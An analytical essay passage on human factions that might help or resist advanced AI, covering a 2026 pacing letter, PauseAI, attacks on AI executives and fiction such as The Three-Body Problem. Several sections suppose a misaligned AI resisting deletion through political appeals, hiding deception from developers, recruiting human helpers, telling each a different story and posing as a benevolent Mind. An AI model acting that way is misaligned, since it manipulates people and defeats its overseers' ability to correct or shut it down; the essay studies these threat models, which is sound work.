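De Garis assumed that the people who build advanced machines and the people who fear them would mostly be on opposite sides. An open letter published by AI company employees on 28 July 2026 doesn't fit this division, because it asks the US for a way to pace AI. It launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

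The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

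That modest request helped the letter attract people who disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, would like the companies to start designing the tools themselves. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

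The signatories want to build very powerful AI but also be able to stop, so they are neither Cosmists nor Terrans. A successionist could sign the letter too, fearing that a race would produce a stupid and destructive successor.

### The nearest thing to Terrans

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch and led its first US protest in 2023, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in October 2026 that Congress had suddenly become interested. A few days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned the public about AI, her volunteers visited congressional offices and found staff asking for details of possible laws. Her account favours her movement, but Shapira, who also volunteers for it, noticed the same change in his own calls.

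Elmore goes further than most critics of the industry by arguing for jailing AI developers. But she would do that by law, and she describes a pause as the step before a democratic decision about what to do next, whereas a Terran would already have decided. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but only until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a populist who once worked for Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

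Religious concern about AI has often focused on how people live and work. In May 2025 Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Leo XIII, the previous pope of that name, had written about the industrial revolution.

People who fear extinction are also split over tactics. Scott Alexander opposes telling worried employees and companies to stop work at once, whatever their rivals do. He thinks that if attempts at a global pause fail, humanity will need people who care about alignment inside the companies. The blogger thezvi replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and that resignations clearly raise the alarm.

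Resignations affect the risk of collaboration because they change who is left at a company. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 20 of them successionists, and 500 worried colleagues resign. The successionists' share doubles from 2% to 4%, and fewer colleagues would object if they argued for weaker controls. Resignations may still be worthwhile if they persuade governments to act.

### Violence so far

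In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. De Garis had predicted attacks on the heads of AI companies, and the suspect seems to have had a Terran's motives. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes essays in which the 20-year-old suspect compared building AI to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilisation, and praised warriors willing to kill for their ideas. He was still awaiting a preliminary hearing that July, although the headline treats him as guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports new details about his mental health.

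Two other incidents that month are weaker evidence for de Garis. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) reports that someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's house two days later. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, which doesn't suggest a political plot. About a week before, someone fired about 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". That attacker evidently objected to data centres, but may have had no opinion about AI's long-term future. Nobody was hurt in any of the three incidents.

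None of this comes close to a campaign of assassination, and we know of no violence by people who want AI to take over. That fits de Garis's theory, in which the Terrans attack first, but almost any level of violence today would fit it, because he expects the war decades from now.

### What would make de Garis's division more likely?

Politics could divide into pro-AI and anti-AI camps much sooner if a popular AI asked for political support. Someone who wants to take an AI's side now has little to vote for. That would change if an AI used by millions of people said it was conscious, asked not to be deleted, and named the candidates who had promised to protect it. Some users would believe it, and others would be horrified that a machine was interfering in an election. Politicians would have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company may delete the AI without a court's permission.

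The AI's supporters could still disagree about how much power it should have. Lemoine, for example, expected humans to stay in charge. A movement for AI rights might contain many people like him and only a few successionists. It would move closer to Cosmism if its members began to accept serious danger to other people for the AI's sake, especially after seeing that danger themselves.

Economic dependence could have a similar effect. If an AI ran a region's hospitals and paid its pensions, the residents might oppose shutting it down even after learning that it had deceived its developers. They would be protecting their own interests, even if they had no views about the future of intelligence.

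### Would open factions make secret help less likely?

An open pro-AI movement would give sympathisers lawful ways to act. An engineer who could join a campaign, donate to candidates and argue for AI rights in public might feel less need to act in secret. PauseAI made the same argument about its own side after the attack on Altman's home, warning that more people with legitimate concerns may act alone if they have no peaceful channels.

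The suspect's history gives this only mixed support. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and a moderator warned him about one of them. If he is guilty, access to a peaceful movement did not stop him. But somebody did notice him because he was a member, although nobody could have known from one ambiguous message what he would do.

Lawful pressure from AI company staff can also work. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Employees who have seen colleagues succeed this way may be more willing to try persuasion first.

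However, an open faction would help an AI find recruits, as the American Communist Party helped Soviet intelligence. A misaligned AI could search a membership list, and it might not need to hide its first requests, since asking a member to write to a senator is legal. If the faction kept losing elections, some members might also decide that lawful methods were useless.

The danger depends on the number of sympathisers and how likely each one is to act. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees are sympathisers, and each has a 0.5% chance of secretly helping an AI. The expected number of helpers is then 0.1. If an open movement tripled the number of sympathisers but halved each one's chance of acting, the expected number would rise to 0.15. If it halved that chance but only doubled the number of sympathisers, the expected number would stay at 0.1.

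Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The outlet would probably work best for someone who wants AIs in general to be treated well, because a campaign can pursue that goal for years. It would do little for an engineer who believes her company will delete a particular model tonight.

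## What does fiction say about people who side with a nonhuman power?

No large movement has yet formed on behalf of an AI, but novelists have imagined people organising to help a nonhuman power. These characters act because they despair of humanity, revere the nonhuman power, hope to save their families, want a reward or expect kinder rulers. Technologists have said things that resemble some of these motives. Fiction is not evidence of how many real people would help a misaligned AI, because authors invent both the traitors and the beings they serve.

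### Ye Wenjie's invitation

Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* came out in China in 2008 and in English in 2014. Its most important traitor is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist. Red Guards kill her father, a physics professor, during the Cultural Revolution. The authorities send her to Inner Mongolia, where she watches loggers destroy ancient forests and reads *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. She makes a modest attempt to stop the logging, and officials imprison her for it.

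In Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie concludes that humans can no more awaken morally by themselves than lift themselves off the earth by their own hair, so the awakening will require "a force outside the human race" (quoted in Erney, 2021, *Ecological Science Fiction with Chinese Characteristics*). She later gains access to a powerful radio transmitter and contacts Trisolaris, a civilisation about four light years away. When a Trisolaran listener warns her not to answer, she replies, "Come here! I will help you conquer this world."

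Ye wants the aliens to solve problems that she thinks humans can't. Even if she is right about humans, it doesn't follow that these aliens would solve them. Almost all she knows about the Trisolarans is that one of them thinks they are dangerous. An engineer who despaired of human government might make the same mistake with an escaping AI. Like Ye, the listener is a traitor who has given up on his own civilisation and thinks better of one he has never seen. He tells his ruler that he is tired of a life with nothing in it but the fight for survival.

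The magazine Law & Liberty says that in the Netflix adaptation, the older Ye wavers between hoping that the aliens will save humanity and expecting them to destroy it. It adds that her psychology is not fictional. That may be so, but few people have her history, and she has it partly because the plot requires it. City Journal points out that she must lose faith in humanity before readers can believe that she would betray it. The first Chinese edition put the Cultural Revolution chapters in the middle of the book out of concern that they were politically sensitive, and the English translation moved them to the beginning.

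Real people's motives don't have to be as convincing as those of fictional characters. Russell McNutt, one of the engineers who agreed to spy for the Soviet Union, refused to move where the KGB wanted him partly because he had invested in a summer resort, a detail that a thriller writer would probably have left out.

### Adventists, Redemptionists and Survivors

Ye becomes commander of the Earth-Trisolaris Organization (ETO), which prepares for the aliens' arrival under the slogan "Eliminate human tyranny!" Its founder and main backer is Mike Evans, an oil billionaire's son who feels guilty about his family's oil spills. He first tries to save a rare kind of swallow. Later he turns Peter Singer's case against speciesism into what he calls "Pan-Species Communism", whose principle is "All lives are equal".

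Evans's principle gives him no reason to want humanity destroyed, since human lives would count equally too. He also has no evidence that the Trisolarans care about swallows. Erney finds the members' faith in alien rule implausible and thinks the extremists among them are caricatures of environmentalists.

The ETO's members agree on inviting the aliens but not on what should happen next. LitCharts' *The Three-Body Problem*, a study guide, describes three factions:

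- The *Adventists* want the aliens to destroy humanity. Evans, who is one of them, says, "We don't know what extraterrestrial civilization is like, but we know humanity."
- The *Redemptionists* worship the Trisolarans and want the two civilisations to coexist. Trisolaris has three suns, whose movements are so hard to predict that they keep ruining its civilisation, and the Redemptionists regard solving this problem as a religious act.
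- The *Survivors* expect a war and want to outlast it. The alien fleet will take more than four centuries to arrive, so they are really hoping that the Trisolarans will spare their descendants.

Education and status matter a great deal in the book. Most ordinary people hesitate to betray their families, but many ETO members are intellectuals who judge humanity in the abstract and find it disappointing. About 300 people attend one meeting, and SuperSummary's *The Three-Body Problem* quotes a description of some of them as "celebrities and elites of various fields". The ETO also finds recruits through a difficult virtual-reality game about Trisolaris. Its organisers contact the players who get furthest and recruit those who sympathise, which must favour people with scientific training and free time. The Survivors tend to come from lower social classes than the other two factions, and their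 motive is the least grand.

Liu's explanation for the elite membership is only a conjecture, and research on real political extremists found almost no correlation between education and radical behaviour. But he is surely right that educated traitors can do more damage. The aliens want to stop human science from advancing before their fleet arrives, and they need helpers who know how research works. According to SuperSummary, most governments in the novel dismiss the ETO as a ridiculous fringe movement and let it grow "semi-openly".

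The factions eventually turn on each other. Solving the three-body problem might let the Trisolarans stay home, which the Adventists badly want to prevent. In LitCharts' *Chapter 21 Rebels of Earth*, the Adventist Pan Han freely admits to murdering Shen Yufei, a Redemptionist, and calls her a traitor. The Adventists have also kept most of the aliens' messages to themselves, so the Redemptionists seldom hear from the beings they worship.

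A misaligned AI's helpers could be just as divided. One might want humanity gone, while another might expect a golden age for everyone and go to the police on learning what the first wanted. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep them apart and tell each a different story. The aliens in the novel, whose last message to humanity is "You're bugs!", don't seem to value their followers much.

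### Cypher's steak

In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, Cypher sides with the machines for a more comfortable life, not because of any view about who deserves to inherit the Earth. The machines have taken over the planet and keep most people unconscious in pods, living in a simulation of the late twentieth century. Cypher belongs to a small crew that has escaped. After nine years of cold and bad food, he discusses a deal with the machines over a steak that he knows isn't real. He agrees to deliver his captain, Morpheus, and in return, they will put him back in the simulation as somebody rich and important, with no memory of the real world.

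Cypher, in *The Matrix*, is an insider, and he kills two crewmates just by unplugging them while their minds are inside the simulation. He also resents Morpheus, so his reasons aren't purely material. But his bargain with the machines is bad even for a selfish man, because once they had erased his memory, he couldn't tell whether they had kept their promise. If an AI offered an engineer a fortune to free it, she should have the same worry, unless it paid her in advance.

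No technologist quoted in earlier sections says anything like this, but people who can be bought seldom admit it. Cypher still resembles the American spies Katherine Herbig studied more than Ye does, because those spies acted for money more often than for a cause.

### Surrender to kind rulers

Liu has called his work "a clumsy imitation" of Arthur C. Clarke, whose 1953 novel *Childhood's End* is about a much gentler conquest. Alien ships appear over the world's great cities, and their crews, the Overlords, end war and poverty. A few people resist at first, but most come to accept the new rulers and live comfortably under them.

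In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, the alien Overlords hide their appearance for fifty years because they look like devils, and they hide their purpose for even longer. They have come to watch over the last generation of human children, who develop strange mental powers and join a vast collective mind, leaving the rest of humanity to die out. Nobody has to betray anyone for this to happen. People consent to good government and learn its purpose too late to do anything about it. This should trouble anyone who would hand power to an AI because it had governed well for a few decades.

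The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks was more hopeful. In his Culture novels, published from 1987, superintelligent AIs called Minds run an interstellar society in which nobody is poor and people can do almost anything they like. Humans have little power over how the society works. In a 1994 essay, Banks described humans' status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites" (quoted in Boucher and McAvan, 2026, *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*).

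Banks gave some of his best lines to characters who dislike this arrangement. Ziller, a visitor in *Look to Windward*, says the Culture's citizens have removed nearly every danger from their lives and now recreate dangers because those lives are so hollow. In *Consider Phlebas*, a spy called Horza fights for a violent religious empire of aliens because machines rule the Culture. He doesn't deny that his allies kill people, but he says they are at least "on the side of life". Horza is an unusual collaborator because he helps one nonhuman power to stop another.

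The Minds, the AIs that run the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels, are kind but not always honest. In *The Player of Games*, they manoeuvre a champion game player into a tournament in a cruel empire, and his success helps to destroy it. He doesn't understand what they have used him for until it is over. Even a well-meaning AI could deceive the humans who work for it, so its good intentions wouldn't be enough to make their consent meaningful.

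### The founders who like the Culture

Several technology leaders have praised these books. Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Elon Musk described himself as a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named his family office after the novel *Excession*. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list. Dario Amodei discussed the same novel in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and wrote that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy." Boucher and McAvan also count Sam Altman among the declared fans, but their only evidence is that commentators associate OpenAI's plans with the books.

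Parekh describes a collection of remarks about the good future by Musk and the co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The collection records whether each of them cites the Culture and whether they accept that humans might end up as the AIs' well-kept pets. In 2015 Musk feared that humans would become something like an AI's pet Labrador, but according to the collection he had accepted this prospect by 2026. Parekh calls Amodei's position ambiguous.

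Someone who hopes for a future like the Culture is much closer to handoverism than to successionism, because humans in the Culture live long and enjoyable lives. He may not even be a handoverist, since a reader can love the abundance, the tolerance and the enormous spaceships without having thought much about who is in charge. Amodei praises the Culture's values, and Hassabis has described it as a universe in which humanity "co-exists" with AI. Anyone who wants to live there needs the Minds to be benevolent, and so has good reason to fear a misaligned AI.

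Boucher and McAvan think the founders misread Banks, who was a socialist, and miss his irony. On this view, the promise of a machine-run paradise later helps excuse lost jobs and concentrated power now. Boucher and McAvan also suspect that some technology leaders see themselves as similar to Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does bad things for good ends. The books could plausibly ease a powerful person's conscience. However, the quotations show only that the founders share a favourite author, not that any founder made a decision because of him. Boucher and McAvan accept that fiction doesn't strictly determine what people do.

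The enthusiasm extends beyond billionaires. The playwright Gasda (2025) recalls that a programmer in San Francisco asked him, after a preview of his play about AI, whether he had heard of the Culture. Gasda believes that visions like this drive the whole AI community, but the programmer may have been a keener reader than most.

### Comparing the characters with real people

| Motive | Fictional example | Closest real case | How close is it? |
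|---|---|---|---|
| Despair of humanity | Ye and the Adventists | Sutton calls the present "pretty bad" | Distant, as he wants change to be voluntary |
| Reverence | The Redemptionists | Levandowski's church for an AI "Godhead" | Fairly close, but the church spoke of a peaceful transition |
| Bargaining | The Survivors | The AI developer Teslo met, who feared extinction more than AI rule | Partial, as he was resigned and had offered an AI nothing |
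| Reward | Cypher | No recorded statement | Common among real spies |
| Consent to kind rule | The Culture's citizens | Alexander's handoverism, Musk's and Hassabis's praise for the Culture | Close |

The people in the table most closely match the fictional characters with the mildest motive. None of them has said, as Evans does, that he would take his chances with any alien power because he knows what humans are like.

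None of the traitors above acts from pity, perhaps because a conquering fleet or a godlike Mind doesn't seem to need any. Someone who had studied only Liu, Clarke, Banks and *The Matrix* would therefore miss the motive with the clearest real example, Blake Lemoine, whom Google dismissed after he publicly took a chatbot's side. Pity does appear in other stories, such as the 2014 film *Ex Machina*. A young programmer helps a robot escape because he is attracted to her and believes that her maker will wipe her mind, and she leaves him locked in the building.

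### Why a story can't supply a base rate

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains why it is a mistake to reason from such examples at all. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, found that people he talked to kept bringing up *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films. They treated the films like history, as if the events had happened on another planet, though they didn't believe the films were prophecies. He caught himself doing the same when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that the man didn't exist and that Vinge had chosen to write him that way.

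His main objection is that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true.

Yudkowsky also thinks people underestimate how much evidence they would need before a film's plot was worth discussing. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that an idea is true. He calls the future in *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, meaning that it starts with odds of about one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or one in 10<sup>30</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be one to four, and another seven would make them 32 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the idea a serious question, and somebody who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*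 treats it as one without that evidence. The number 100 is only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any detailed plot.

The same problem affects any attempt to use fiction to estimate how many people would side with an AI. Suppose one insider in 1,000 would help a misaligned AI. A novelist who chose insiders at random would write, on average, 999 books about people who report the alert for every book about a traitor, and nobody would publish the 999. Liu could have written the same novel whether the true rate was one in ten or one in a million, so the novel is no evidence for either.

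Authors also decide how their stories turn out. The Trisolarans despise humans because Liu made them that way, and the Culture's Minds are benevolent because Banks wanted to describe a society he would have liked to live in. Neither successionists nor their opponents can therefore use these stories to show whether superintelligent machines would be kind or cruel.

Fiction is more useful for suggesting questions. An interviewer who had read Liu might ask a successionist what he hopes will happen to humans after AI takes over, because people who agree about AI's right to rule could disagree completely about that. She might also ask what evidence would make him change sides.

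People also use stories to express their own political views, and writers have little control over this. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, describes how people in Chinese online debates use Liu's plot and characters to argue for authoritarian politics, although Liu says he doesn't write disguised commentary on the present. In the United States, the reactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin took the "red pill", which wakes people from the simulation in *The Matrix*, and used it as a name for conversion to his own views.

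A misaligned AI could also borrow from fiction. Its training data would probably include discussions of all these books, and an employee might have told it that he loved Banks. It could then describe itself to him as a young Mind held back by frightened people, and he might feel sure that it would turn out to be as benevolent as the Minds in Banks's novels.
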